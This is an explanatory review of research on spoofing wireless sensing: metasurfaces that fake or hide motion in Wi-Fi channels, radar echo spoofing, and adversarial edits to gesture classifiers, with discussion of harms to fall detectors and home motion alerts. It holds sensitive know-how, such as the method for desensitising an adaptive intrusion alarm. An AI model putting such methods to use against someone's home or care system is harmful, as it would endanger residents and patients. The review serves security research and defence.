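A metasurface can change the radio channel in a room without transmitting anything. It reflects the signals that the router already sends, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the next packet, tamper with the router or build a relay like the one WiAdv needs. The panels in the experiments below are roughly the size of a small poster and hold 256 reflecting elements. In the simplest design, each element has two states that reflect the wave with opposite signs.

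### What the panel adds to the channel

The panel adds the term H_meta to the channel. It is a sum over the elements:

H_meta = r₁H₁ + r₂H₂ + … + r_L H_L

H₁ is the path from the router to the receiver via the first element, and r₁ is +1 or −1, depending on the element's state.

Suppose the static channel is 1.0 and the panel has only four elements, each of which adds or subtracts 0.05. If all four subtract, the channel is 0.8. Switching them one at a time raises it to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and then 1.2. If the panel repeated the sequence 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 seventeen times a second, it would roughly imitate the moving hand in the earlier example. Real elements contribute with many different phases, and 256 of them have 2²⁵⁶ configurations, so an attacker can choose much finer steps.

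But each configuration affects every antenna and subcarrier at once. Suppose a second antenna also has a static channel of 1.0, but two of the four contributions arrive there with the opposite sign. The configuration that produces 1.2 at the first antenna produces 1.0 at the second, and no configuration produces 1.2 at both. The panel still gives the attacker more freedom than a false preamble, which can't change the ratio between the antennas.

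The panel also can't amplify the signal or remove the static paths. In the example, the channel never falls below 0.8, so the panel couldn't reproduce the effect of a person who blocks the direct path and halves the signal. The reflected power falls with the square of each distance, from the router to the panel and from the panel to the receiver, so doubling both leaves a sixteenth of the power.

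### Random switching

Researchers have also used metasurfaces to protect people from unwanted sensing. *IRShield* (Staat, Mulzer and colleagues, 2021) places a panel next to a Wi-Fi device to stop an eavesdropper outside from detecting movement in the room. The panel flips a few randomly chosen elements, then inverts every element, and repeats this with random pauses. The inversion changes the sign of H_meta, which would turn a channel of 1.2 into 0.8 in the four-element example.

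The eavesdropper measures how much the CSI amplitude varies within each second and compares this with a threshold derived from a recording of the empty room. With IRShield running, even the empty room produces strong variation, so the threshold ends up too high. In an office test, a rotating metal sheet served as the source of movement. Across four combinations of device and eavesdropper positions, the detection rate was 35% to 100% without IRShield and at most 5% with it.

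An eavesdropper who chose a lower threshold would detect more movement. In the position least favourable to IRShield, an eavesdropper using one such threshold detected 55% of the movement with 2% false alarms. Movement on or near the direct path was especially hard to hide. In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, Staat, Paar and Kumar (2025) gave the eavesdropper a panel too, which raised the detection rate from 45% to 86% under certain conditions.

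The same random switching could falsify a legitimate motion detector's result, but it would not let the attacker choose which activity to fake. The effect would depend on when the switching started. A detector that calibrated itself while the panel was running might miss real movement, while one that calibrated before the panel started might report movement in an empty room.

### Hiding an intruder

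*RIStealth* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a panel to hide a moving person from a Wi-Fi intrusion alarm. Such alarms often adapt their threshold to recent background variation, to avoid false alarms when the radio environment becomes noisier. An attacker can therefore raise the threshold by slowly increasing the variation.

For example, an alarm might set its threshold at three times the recent variation. If the variation is 1, the threshold is 3, and an intruder who causes a variation of 8 triggers the alarm. Suppose the panel first raises the background to 2.5, which is below the threshold. The threshold then rises to 7.5, so the panel can raise the background to 7, which would have triggered the alarm at the start. Once the threshold has risen to 21, the intruder wouldn't trigger the alarm even if their 8 added fully to the panel's 7, for a total of 15.

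The panel has to be close to the Wi-Fi devices to do this, so the intruder first carries it towards them while it directs its reflections towards the floor and away from the receiver. Once close enough, the intruder puts the panel down and starts raising the threshold. The intruder doesn't know the alarm's settings or the exact positions of its devices in advance, but estimates the positions from the strength of their signals.

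Zhou and colleagues report that the attack reduced the detection rate from 95.1% to 16.4%, which would still leave a burglar at considerable risk of being detected. The second phase also relies on the alarm's adaptive threshold. An alarm with a fixed threshold would not become less sensitive, and the extra variation might set it off.

### Imitating a Doppler shift

A panel can also make a recogniser report a particular activity. *RISiren* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) switches the panel between two configurations, one that focuses the reflection on the receiver and one that sends as little as possible towards it. If a full cycle takes 50 milliseconds, the CSI amplitude rises and falls 20 times a second. The Doppler spectrum then contains a 20 Hz component, as it would if a reflected path were changing length at a steady speed.

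The attacker can imitate a whole activity by varying the switching rate. Jiang and colleagues chose walking because it lasts longer and is more regular than most other activities. A genetic algorithm adjusted the switching rates until the strongest frequency changed over time as it did in a recording of a real walk. The attacker aims to hide a fall by making the system report that the person is walking.

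The researchers tested this with seven volunteers and five classifiers, which they rebuilt from three published systems. Without an attack, the classifiers were 88.3% to 97.4% accurate. With the panel one metre from the transmitter, each classifier labelled more than 94% of the falls as walking. The two configurations had to differ strongly in the power they sent to the receiver. With the same switching pattern but random configurations, the success rate was 22%, compared with 95% for the full method.

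Unlike WiAdv, RISiren doesn't need the recogniser's confidence scores. The attacker does need to know the rough directions of the transmitter and receiver, but attacks still succeeded 78.1% of the time with the receiver up to 10 degrees away from the assumed direction. Distance reduced the success rate more, from 66.7% with the panel seven metres from the transmitter to 10.1% at ten metres, which the researchers nevertheless call the maximum range. The rate also fell as the victim added receivers, to just over 50% with three. The researchers ran only ten tests for each variable they changed, so small differences between these conditions mean little.

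The evidence on gestures is weaker. RISiren reduced a recogniser's accuracy on four gestures to below the 25% expected from random guessing, but Jiang and colleagues don't report whether it could produce a chosen gesture. They describe the target as a reproduction of Widar3.0, but their version took CSI amplitude as input instead of Widar3.0's velocity profiles. The result therefore doesn't show that the panel could fool the original system.

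Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy because two existing interference checks, one based on the correlation between subcarriers and the other on packet loss, did not detect it. Both checks are meant to detect foreign transmissions, and a panel produces none. Kortz and colleagues examined the channel itself and found that RISiren makes it jump between two levels in a rectangular pattern. A moving body changes the channel gradually, so this pattern would reveal the attack even though the Doppler spectrum looks right.

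### Replaying a recorded channel

To avoid such patterns, Kortz and colleagues record the channel during a real event and reproduce it one measurement at a time. A two-second wave recorded at 50 measurements a second consists of 100 channel states, so the attacker looks for 100 matching surface configurations and plays them in order. Unlike RISiren, which is designed to match a feature that the recogniser extracts, this attack is designed to match the measurement itself. If it succeeds, the features and the label match as well, whatever software the victim uses. Kortz and colleagues call the result a "physical deepfake".

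The attacker first has to learn how each configuration changes the victim's channel. Measuring all 2²⁵⁶ configurations is impossible, so the attacker measures a sample and trains a neural network as a surrogate model to predict the rest. One part of the network adds up the elements' contributions, as in the formula above. The other part corrects for how neighbouring elements affect each other.

The attacker can then use gradients to find a configuration, because the search only has to match the channel and its gradients never pass through the victim's software. WiAdv couldn't use gradients because Widar3.0's processing blocked them. However, each element is a switch with two states, so it has no useful derivative. The search therefore gives each element a continuous value and rounds it to one of the two states to predict the channel, but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.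 It then tries flipping individual elements and pairs to reduce the remaining error.

This took about 3.5 seconds per channel state on a powerful graphics processor, or nearly six minutes for the two-second wave. The attacker must therefore prepare the replay in advance and can't adapt it to what is happening in the room.

### How accurate was the replay?

Kortz and colleagues measure the error as the energy of the difference between the recorded and replayed channels, divided by the energy of the recorded channel. In the laboratory, they replayed walking, clapping and sitting down for one pair of antennas at one frequency. The error was between −37.3 and −36.3 dB, or about 0.02% of the channel's energy. Repeated measurements of an unchanged channel differed by −41.1 dB, or about 0.008%. The replay error is small even compared with the echo from the moving hand in the earlier example, which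 has a tenth of the static amplitude and therefore 1% of the static energy.

The replay became less accurate when one configuration had to fit many measurements. For clapping across all 16 antenna pairs and a 160 MHz band, the error was −26.7 dB, or about 0.2%. The channel still roughly followed the course of the real event, but it failed the researchers' measurement-level test for success, which allowed just enough error for 99% of repeated measurements of an unchanged channel to pass.

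A noisy receiver makes this test easier to pass, because its repeated measurements differ more. Adding noise raised the success rate towards 100%, while more antenna pairs and a wider band lowered it.

Kortz and colleagues regard these success rates as a lower bound, because two genuine claps differ from each other by much more than the measurement noise. A classifier has to accept such differences, so it may also accept an imperfect forgery. This argument is reasonable as far as fooling the classifier goes, but a forgery that fails the test may still contain errors that genuine claps don't. For instance, the search chooses each configuration separately, so the error can jump from one measurement to the next. The researchers' claim that no check of the measurements could expose a physical deepfake applies only to forgeries that pass the test.

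The laboratory results also provide little evidence about fast movements. The equipment took 0.13 seconds to measure all 16 antenna pairs, so it measured each pair fewer than eight times a second. That rate can only capture variations below about 4 Hz, and the moving hand in the earlier example produced variations of 17 Hz.

### How the attacker learns the channel

The attacker can't read the victim's CSI, so the surrogate model needs data from somewhere else. Kortz and colleagues tested five settings:

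| Source of knowledge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls the transmitter and measures the channel in the reverse direction | Walking, clapping and sitting down in the laboratory | Error of about −37 dB for one antenna pair and frequency |
| The attacker overhears BFI | Breathing, with off-the-shelf Wi-Fi devices | Estimates of 9.8 to 10.2 breaths a minute for a target of 10 |
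| The attacker builds a replica of the victim's set-up | Five activities, with off-the-shelf Wi-Fi devices | Intended label in 34.0% of cases |
| The attacker hides an antenna in the victim's room | The same five activities | Intended label in 58.0% of cases |
| The attacker visits once and measures how an object reflects | Three objects in the laboratory | Error of −15.1 to −19.1 dB |

Because BFI is unencrypted, the attacker can switch the panel through known configurations and observe how the reports change. The surrogate model learns to predict the reports directly, so the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the CSI. During the attack, a legitimate device measures the altered channel and reports it accurately, so checking that the report came from the right device would not expose the forgery.

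Kortz and colleagues used this method to replay the BFI of a person breathing ten times a minute, and three published breathing monitors reported nearly that rate. Breathing is much slower and more regular than a gesture, and the monitors only had to output one number. The experiment shows that BFI can give an attacker enough information to control a panel, but it doesn't show that the attacker could forge a gesture this way.

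An attacker could also use BFI against a recogniser that uses CSI, by reconstructing the CSI from it. Zhang and colleagues did this in BFIAttack, their attack on authentication and key generation. When a device has several antennas, different channels can produce the same report, so they discarded physically implausible candidates. They succeeded in 73% of cases within five attempts. A metasurface attacker might use such a reconstruction to train the surrogate model, but neither team tested this. An authentication system may accept a rougher reconstruction than a replay requires.

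In the last setting in the table, the attacker copies an object instead of a recorded event. The researchers configured the panel to imitate the reflections of two cardboard sheets with metallic letters and of an irregular metal object. Each copy resembled the original more closely than any other object did, even when the researchers moved the panel along a 44 cm track. An attacker could replace an object with the panel and move the panel to imitate the object's movement. But the researchers compared only the reflections and did not test whether a recogniser would report an activity.

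### Forged activities on ordinary Wi-Fi devices

The replica and the hidden antenna provide the most direct evidence about activity recognition. The victim's system used one link between two off-the-shelf Wi-Fi devices. Kortz and colleagues recorded clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving 30 times each, then trained a small neural network on the Doppler spectra. The network labelled 92.0% of genuine recordings correctly.

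The researchers then gave the classifier the attacker's recordings of real activities, the panel's replays of them, and replays with the measurements in random order. The table shows how often the classifier chose the intended label.

| Input | Replica | Hidden antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's recordings | 46.7% | 90.7% |
| Replays | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Replays in random order | 20.7% | 19.3% |

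Guessing would give a rate of 20%, and the replays in random order did no better. They contained the same amplitudes as the ordered replays but not the pattern of a movement, so the higher rates for the ordered replays come from the forged movement and not just from the disturbance.

The two methods failed for different reasons. With the replica, the classifier recognised fewer than half of the attacker's recordings before the panel replayed them. The attacker had recorded separate performances in another room, and the replica also responded to the panel differently from the real set-up. With the hidden antenna, the recordings were nearly as good as the victim's own, but replaying them through the panel lost a third of the correct labels. Better control of the panel would therefore help more with the hidden antenna, while the replica first needs recordings that the victim's classifier can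 recognise.

The 58% result also depended on an unusually good antenna position, at the mirror image of the victim's antenna, with the transmitter and the panel on the line of symmetry. The attacker used this antenna to record real activities in the victim's room. Such recording is feasible if the occupants often walk or wave, but an attacker who wanted to fake a fall might wait a long time for a real one. Neither this experiment nor the one with the replica included falls.

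The wrong labels were mostly "clapping" and "walking". Kortz and colleagues explain that the error changed from packet to packet, which added noise across a wide range of Doppler frequencies and masked slow activities such as sitting down. The average error with the hidden antenna was −14.5 dB, or 3.5% of the channel's energy, more than three times the energy of the hand's echo in the earlier example. Part of this error may have been constant, and Doppler processing would have removed that part. Even so, the forgery was much cruder than in the laboratory. The bias toward clapping and walking would help an attacker who wanted a false report of walking but hinder one who wanted a false report of sitting down.

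### Access, calibration and real movement

All these attacks require someone to place a panel close to the victim's devices. In laboratory tests by Kortz and colleagues, the panel stood 20 cm from the transmitting antennas, although they point out that a larger panel could work from further away. The panel may not have to be in the same room as the devices. RISiren succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on average with plates of glass, wood, plastic and other materials in front of the panel, but the researchers did not test it behind a real wall. A replay that needs precise control may tolerate obstacles less well.

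Calibration can take time and may attract attention. The surrogate model needed 30,000 measurements to reach the accuracy limit of the laboratory equipment, which would take ten minutes at 50 measurements a second. After a small shift of the receiving antennas, an already trained model needed fewer than 1,000, or less than 20 seconds. The victim's channel fluctuates while the panel goes through its configurations. IRShield used random switching because it can look like movement to a motion detector, although Kortz and colleagues argue that random configurations resemble noise. Their alternative, changing only a few elements at a time, seems safer for the attacker. Building a replica avoids calibration in the victim's room, but the success rate is lower.

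Moving furniture or devices makes the surrogate model outdated. An attacker who controls the transmitter or overhears BFI can keep updating the model, but one who relies on a replica cannot tell from it that anything has changed.

The replay also assumes that nobody moves during the attack. If the forged walk requires a channel of 1.1 and a real hand subtracts 0.1, the receiver measures 1.0. The person also changes the paths to and from the panel, which makes the surrogate model's predictions less accurate. Replaying a recording is therefore better suited to faking activity in an empty room than to hiding a real fall. There is better evidence that RISiren's cruder signal can hide falls, because it only has to be strong enough to drown out the person's movement.

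## How is false motion put into radar-based recognition?

An attacker can inject false motion by sending back a modified copy of the radar's signal, which the radar processes like any other echo. There is no separate router whose reference symbols the attacker could alter, because the radar sends the signal and measures the echo itself.

Nallabolu, Rodriguez and Li (2023) found in *Emulation and Malicious Attacks to Doppler and FMCW Radars* that earlier work on radar spoofing dealt mostly with automotive radars, and Geng and colleagues observe the same of attacks that use fixed reflecting tags. A false echo works the same way on a radar that monitors people. However, a car's radar mainly has to detect obstacles, so success against it doesn't show that a false echo would pass for a gesture.

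### Distance from delay, velocity from phase

The frequency of a chirp rises steadily with a slope S. An object at distance d returns the chirp after a delay of τ = 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the radar is already sending a higher frequency. The difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies is the beat frequency, which Han and colleagues give as

f_b = Sτ = 2dS/c

If the slope is 60 MHz per microsecond, an attacker who delays the echo by another 10 nanoseconds raises the beat frequency by 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 MHz. Radio waves travel 3 m in 10 nanoseconds, and the radar halves this distance to account for the round trip, so the object appears 1.5 m further away.

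Velocity requires a finer measurement. Someone who walks away at 1 m/s moves only 0.5 mm between two chirps sent half a millisecond apart. This changes the beat frequency by 200 Hz, whereas a chirp lasting 50 microseconds can only separate frequencies about 20,000 Hz apart. The phase is much more sensitive. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, and the round trip has grown by 1 mm, so the phase turns by a fifth of a circle, or 72 degrees. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, give the general relation

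v = λΔφ/(4πt_c)

where λ is the wavelength, Δφ is the phase change in radians and t_c is the time between chirps.

The radar's software uses one Fourier transform to sort the echoes by distance and a second, across many chirps, to sort them by velocity. This produces a range-Doppler frame, a grid with distance along one axis and velocity along the other, in which brighter cells represent stronger echoes. A gesture becomes a short sequence of these frames, which a neural network can classify much as it would a video.

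To imitate the person in this example, an attacker has to increase the delay by 6.7 nanoseconds every second and shift the phase by 72 degrees with every chirp. *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) describes this combination for vehicle radar, where the delay sets a false obstacle's distance and the phase steps set its velocity. If the attacker changes only the phase, the radar shows someone walking at 1 m/s but staying in the same place. A convincing walk also needs more than one velocity, because the arms and legs swing while the torso moves forward.

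### Returning the radar's own chirp

An attacker who generates their own chirps has to time them precisely, because starting one microsecond late puts the false person 150 m too far away. It is easier to receive the radar's chirp, modify it and send it back, as the WiAdv relay did with Wi-Fi packets. The copy then starts at the right time, apart from the short delay inside the attacker's device.

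The attacker can shift the copy's frequency instead of controlling that delay to the nanosecond, because the radar calculates distance from a frequency difference. Lowering the frequency by 600 kHz has the same effect as delaying the copy by 10 nanoseconds. Raising it makes the false person appear closer, even closer than the attacker's device, which a delay alone cannot do.

However, the attacker must know the chirp's slope to choose the distance accurately. If the slope were 30 MHz per microsecond instead of 60, the same 600 kHz frequency shift would move the false person by 3 m instead of 1.5 m.

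### A false walk and a false breath

Nallabolu and colleagues tested this approach over the air on their own radar, which operates at about 5.8 GHz and can send either chirps or a constant frequency. In constant-frequency mode, it works as a Doppler radar, which measures velocity but not distance.

The researchers used this mode for the walking test. At 5.8 GHz, someone walking away at 1 m/s lowers the frequency of the echo by about 39 Hz. They recorded the radar's output while a person walked away from it, then placed their device 2.5 m from the radar and used the recording to shift the frequency of the radar's signal from moment to moment. The resulting spectrogram, which shows the strength of each Doppler frequency over time, looked very similar to that of the real walk. Swapping the recording's two channels made the false person appear to approach the radar instead.

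The researchers compared the spectrograms by eye and gave no numerical measure of their similarity. The test was also easier than an attack on a radar that measures distance, where the false person would have to appear to move across the room as well as produce the right velocities. The attacker also needs a suitable recording. Nallabolu and colleagues recorded theirs with the same radar they attacked, although they suggest that a recording from an identical radar or an artificial signal would also work.

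Many presence detectors recognise a person who is sitting still by the small movements of the chest. Rodriguez, Wang and Li, in *Spoofing Attacks to Radar Motion Sensors with Portable RF Devices*, had earlier imitated breathing and heartbeat with a phase shifter, a component that changes a signal's phase under electronic control. Nallabolu and colleagues switched the radar to chirps for their breathing test and applied the same idea. Their device shifted the phase back and forth by 50 degrees, 15 times a minute, which corresponds to a chest movement of 3.5 mm at the radar's wavelength of about 5 cm. A weaker phase variation imitated a heartbeat at 72 beats a minute.

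The radar detected both rhythms. The device was 1.5 m away, but the radar placed the false person at 2.4 m because the signal took about 6 nanoseconds to pass through the device. The researchers switched the radar and the device on at different times to confirm that the attack needed no synchronisation. The attack also worked through a wall 25 cm thick.

In another version, the device also shifted the frequency to control how far away the false person appeared. From 1.5 m away, it made the person appear at 4.9 m or 1.65 m. This version requires the attacker to know the chirp's parameters and the distance to the radar, and the researchers assumed the attacker did.

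The frequency shift can also create an unwanted Doppler shift. The radar sent 250 chirps a second, so a 700 Hz shift completes 700/250 = 2.8 cycles from one chirp to the next. Because the radar measures the phase only at each chirp, this is indistinguishable from a step of a fifth of a cycle backwards. At 250 chirps a second, these steps produce a false Doppler shift of 50 Hz, which Nallabolu and colleagues measured. It corresponds to a speed of nearly 1.3 m/s, although the false person's distance doesn't change. A 1,500 Hz shift has no such effect because it completes exactly six cycles from one chirp to the next. To place the false person at an arbitrary distance without this effect, an attacker has to control the phase of the shift as well as its frequency.

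The false breathing deceived two methods of detecting people. One filters out stationary echoes and keeps whatever moves. The other looks for distances at which the strength of the echo fluctuates, since a body is uneven and never quite still. The device's echo was too steady for the second method, so the researchers varied the strength of its amplifier 20 times a second. This worked, although they acknowledge that it doesn't truly imitate a body. It also left a small 20 Hz component in the phase.

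These results show that an attacker could make a presence detector report a motionless person in an empty room. In the tests without a wall, the device was between 1 and 2.5 m from the radar. The researchers calculated that the versions that shift frequency could work from up to 15 m away. They did not imitate a walking person for the radar in its chirp mode, and left this for future work.

### Ghosts that walk around a room

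*RF-Protect* (Shenoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was designed to protect people at home from a neighbour who tracks them through the wall with a radar that measures distance. The system leaves the residents visible but adds moving false people, or "ghosts", to the radar's picture, so that the neighbour can't tell how many people are at home or where they are.

RF-Protect reflects the radar's signal from antennas mounted on a wall. The system switches an antenna's reflection on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second, which shifts the frequency of part of the reflected signal by the switching rate. At the slope in the earlier example, a rate of 600 kHz would add 1.5 m to the ghost's distance. Raising the rate gradually from 600 to 1,000 kHz would make the ghost appear to walk from 1.5 m to 2.5 m beyond the reflector. To move the ghost sideways, the system switches between antennas,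 because the radar also measures the direction an echo comes from.

On-off switching also produces copies of the signal at other frequencies, which appear as additional ghosts. Shenoy and colleagues explain that one copy, shifted in frequency the opposite way, appears behind the radar or outside the home, and that most of the others are much weaker than the echo of a moving person.

A ghost that kept walking in a circle would be easy to recognise, so the researchers trained a generative adversarial network to produce paths like those of real people. They also added phase changes that imitate breathing. The path the radar measured differed from the intended one by a median of 13 cm in a home and 24 cm in an office.

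Such an error hardly matters for faking a person crossing a room, but it would be large for a gesture, since a hand may move only 30 or 40 cm during a swipe. However, a constant offset would leave the shape of the movement intact, so the median error alone doesn't rule out faking a gesture.

RF-Protect depends less on the exact slope than an attack that needs a particular distance does. If the slope is half the assumed value, the added distance doubles, but the ghost still follows a recognisable path. In the example above, it would also appear to move faster, walking 2 m instead of 1 m in the same time, which might matter to a classifier that distinguishes walking from running.

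An attacker could use RF-Protect's hardware against a home's own radar. RF-Protect lets its user tell a trusted radar which echoes are false, and Shenoy and colleagues showed that the radar could then recover the real paths. An attacker would not share this information.

### From a radar trace to a label

Neither a similar spectrogram nor an accurate path proves that a classifier would report the intended activity. The classifier might rely on details that are hard to see in a spectrogram, such as the timing of the leg movements. It might also accept a much cruder forgery, as Widar3.0 did when it classified WiAdv's signals as gestures they didn't resemble. Finding out requires running the forged traces through an activity classifier and counting the labels, which Nallabolu and colleagues did not do.

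The false walk was so close to the original that it would probably fool a classifier that used only the Doppler spectrogram. A classifier that used range-Doppler frames would be harder to fool with the same device, because the device returns everything from a single distance, while a real body occupies several neighbouring distances at once and its arms and legs have velocities of their own.

The forgeries also don't remove the real person's echo, so if someone falls while a ghost is walking, the radar receives both echoes. A system that tracks the two separately may still report the fall. A system designed to track only one person might follow the stronger echo or mix the two.

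Hiding a real person requires a different approach. Ordean and Garcia used noise to make real objects disappear from a vehicle radar's output. This kind of radar reports an echo as an object only if it exceeds a threshold calculated from the noise at neighbouring distances. Extra noise raises the threshold until the echo falls below it, much as RIStealth made an adaptive intrusion alarm less sensitive. A home radar with this kind of detector could miss a person in the same way, but results from a vehicle radar don't show how often it would miss a fall.

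### Editing the frames that the classifier receives

Researchers who measured labels directly have mostly edited the radar data after it was received. The earliest detailed study of this kind is *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021).

They used 2,347 radar recordings of nine people drumming, shaking a hand, swiping left or right, or giving a thumbs up or down. They tried to get each gesture classified as a chosen wrong one by editing the range-Doppler frames with gradient methods like those described earlier.

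The experiments covered four levels of knowledge:

| Setting | Target's architecture | Target's training data | Target's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known |
| Black-box 1 | Known | Unknown, but similar data available | Unknown |
| Black-box 2 | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| Black-box 3 | Unknown, but a similar model available | Unknown, but similar data available | Unknown |

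Ozbulak and colleagues represented "similar data" by training the surrogate and the target on different people. The models also differed in size and design. One had about 647,000 adjustable parameters, another had 8.1 million, and a third combined a convolutional network with an LSTM. The researchers conclude that the classifiers were vulnerable to both white-box and black-box attacks. Even in the hardest setting, the surrogate and the target were trained on recordings from the same collection. An attacker who had to record gestures with a different radar in a different room would have a less suitable surrogate.

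Ozbulak and colleagues also found that they could change the predicted label by editing only the padding, without touching the frames that contained the gesture. Their networks require exactly 50 frames, so the software pads shorter recordings with copies of a median frame calculated over the whole dataset.

The software pads or trims each recording to 50 frames, roughly the length of the average recording, which lasts 2.16 seconds. At that rate, an average left swipe of 1.6 seconds fills about 37 frames, and the software pads the other 13. An average shake lasts 3 seconds, so the software keeps only the middle 50 frames and adds no padding. This attack therefore works only on recordings shorter than 50 frames.

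The weakness probably exists because the padding always looked the same during training, so the network could not learn that changes in those frames are irrelevant. Its calculation still includes every value in them. Someone who checked only the part of the recording with the gesture would find nothing wrong.

An over-the-air attacker can't use this method, because the software creates the padding after the radar receives the signal. The attacker has to edit the data between that step and the classifier. A system that filled the remaining frames with real measurements from before or after the gesture might be vulnerable to an over-the-air attack, but this experiment didn't test such a system.

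*Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie et al., 2023) reports an average success rate of over 90%, though this attack was also digital. Its perturbations are universal and targeted, so a single pattern makes the classifier assign the same chosen label to recordings of different activities.

Li and colleagues reached a similar success rate with altered Wi-Fi preambles, but they tested their attack over the air. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that universal perturbations of Wi-Fi data were much less effective under physical constraints, which is a good reason not to treat 90% as the success rate of a radio attack. The size of the drop may differ for targeted attacks on radar.

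### What it would take to transmit such an edit

Brightening a cell in a range-Doppler frame has the same effect as adding an echo at that distance and velocity. A device that returns the radar's chirp can add one such echo, and perhaps several, but a digital perturbation may change thousands of cells at once, each by a different amount. Transmitted echoes would also spill into neighbouring cells, so the attacker couldn't set each cell independently.

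Making a cell darker is harder, because the attacker has to cancel a real echo with a copy of the same strength and opposite phase. If the phase is wrong by 29 degrees, half of the echo's amplitude remains. At 60 GHz, this happens if the hand is 0.2 mm from where the attacker expected it. An attacker could look for a perturbation that only adds echoes, but that would rule out many of the edits available to someone with access to the data.

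Attacks on the training data avoid the difficulty of reproducing a finely calculated perturbation. Singha and colleagues only had to change labels, and Bi and colleagues used a metal reflector to change a gesture label over the air in their radar backdoor experiment.

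## What harm could a false label do, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

A false label does harm only if a product or a person acts on it, so the harm depends on what the product does with the label and whether anything else checks it. Hardly anyone will care if a daily activity summary records sitting as walking, but if a fall detector mistakes a fall for another activity, someone may lie on the floor for hours.

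### What people have at home

Comcast, a large American internet provider, added a feature called WiFi Motion to a free package for its internet customers in August 2026 (Comcast, 2026). Customers have to switch it on themselves. Circuit Magazine reports that it covers millions of installed devices, but far fewer households may use it.

Comcast's WiFi Motion uses the customer's router and up to three stationary Wi-Fi devices, according to the company's support page. Each device forms an oval sensing area with the router, and movement inside the oval triggers a notification. The customer learns which device sensed the movement, but not exactly where it happened or what the person was doing. Rogers, a Canadian provider, has a similar feature, and both are off by default.

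These products detect motion but don't recognise gestures or activities. A gesture recogniser has to distinguish between the movements on a list, but a motion detector only detects whether something moved, so an attacker can trigger it without imitating a particular movement. Most of the success rates in the earlier sections are for attacks on gesture or activity labels, so they are weak evidence about WiFi Motion.

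The IEEE 802.11bf amendment, published on 26 September 2025 according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group, could bring sensing to many more devices. *IEEE 802.11bf*, by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, lists user presence detection as one of its applications. The amendment mainly standardises how devices obtain sensing measurements, according to *When Next-Gen Sensing Meets Legacy Wi-Fi* (2025). Product manufacturers still supply the software that turns a measurement into a label such as "wave" or "fall".

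Under the amendment, a device called the initiator requests a measurement. One device then sends an empty packet, and another uses it to measure the channel. The initiator can be the sender, the receiver, both or neither. If it is neither, which is called sensing by proxy, it relies entirely on another device's report. If an attacker has changed the channel, the initiator has no measurement of its own to compare with the false report.

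Products can use Wi-Fi sensing without the new standard. A Comcast executive quoted by TechSpot said in 2026 that the company had spent three years improving WiFi Motion, so its work began before the standard came out.

A false label could do more harm in fall detection. Kortz and colleagues mention fall detection for elderly people and the detection of children left alone in cars among the applications that wireless sensing has enabled. Their mention of these uses doesn't show how many people depend on such systems, or whether a carer relies on the radio signal alone.

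### A command nobody gave

If a push gesture opens the front door, an attacker who can fake that gesture could get in. WiAdv produced the attacker's chosen gesture in about three out of four attempts when nobody was moving, but its designers had to imitate the relay with a cable. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues had already built a working relay in *PhyCloak* (2016). With nobody gesturing, it made a recogniser report the intended gesture in 88.7% of attempts on average, ranging from 80% for a dodge to 95.7% for a pull.

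The recogniser that Qiao and colleagues rebuilt from the published WiSee system was easier to fool than Widar3.0. It reduced each gesture to a sequence of positive and negative Doppler shifts, so a forgery only had to reproduce that sequence, which the researchers knew in advance. But processing in their relay took about 100 nanoseconds, less than the 150 nanoseconds of delay that WiAdv tolerated, so the missing part of the WiAdv experiment looks more achievable.

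The harm a false label does depends on the command it triggers. A resident who sees a lamp come on can switch it off, but may not notice an open door until after a burglary. If the lock also requires a code or the owner's phone nearby, a false gesture alone won't open it.

For most burglars, breaking a window would be easier than building a relay and finding out how the recogniser works. The false gesture's one advantage is that it leaves no damage. A product designer can remove that advantage by requiring more than a gesture to open a door.

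### Falls and care alerts

Labelling a fall as "walking" is dangerous because the detector raises no alarm, so a carer has no reason to call or visit. RISiren produced this error for nearly all falls at close range. A second sensor would help, as would an emergency button if the person is conscious and can reach it.

An attacker doesn't know when someone will fall. If a resident falls twice a year on average and the attack runs for one day, the chance that it covers a fall is about 2/365, or 0.5%. Assuming that falls happen at random, the attack would have to run for about four months to have an even chance of covering one. A system that reported walking day and night for four months would look broken. The attacker could switch the metasurface on only when the resident was moving around, but that would require watching the resident.

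Someone with access to the home could unplug the detector instead. A good product would report the lost connection, whereas a detector that outputs a false label still appears to work. This may matter to an attacker who needs the failure to look like an accident, but few attackers would have that motive, and the attack is complicated.

Interference can happen without anyone intending it, and it can continue for months. An ordinary ZigBee device substantially disturbed recognition in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so a neighbour's smart bulbs are probably a more pressing concern for a care provider than an attack using a metasurface.

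A single false alarm does less harm because someone can phone or visit and find that the resident is well. If false alarms happen every night, staff may start to ignore them or switch the detector off, and then nobody responds to a real fall. An attacker could cause much the same trouble with repeated hoax calls to the care provider, although these would be easier to recognise as deliberate.

Kortz and colleagues, whose metasurface fooled three breathing monitors, warn that falsified vital signs could lead to the wrong medical treatment. A doctor would have to act on the false breathing rate without examining the patient, since an examination could reveal the error. The risk is greater in remote care, where the doctor may have only the monitor's reading.

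A patient's own breathing would also mix with the false signal, so the attack would work best when the bed was empty, for example to hide that a confused patient had got up and left.

### An invented or missed intruder

If Comcast's WiFi Motion reports movement that never happened, the customer gets a notification and has to decide whether the movement was real. Comcast doesn't monitor the alerts, and Techlicious points out that nobody calls the police on the customer's behalf. A camera could show that the hall is empty, but WiFi Motion records no images. Comcast sells cameras and access to emergency services in a separate package for $15 a month.

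In some buildings, an attacker could cause such false alerts without special equipment, just by walking around next door. According to Circuit Magazine, Comcast advises customers in homes with shared walls to lower the sensitivity if movement next door keeps triggering notifications.

Lowering the sensitivity also makes the system more likely to miss a real intruder. RIStealth exploited this trade-off in alarms that adjust their own sensitivity. A WiFi Motion customer might lower the sensitivity by hand after too many false alerts.

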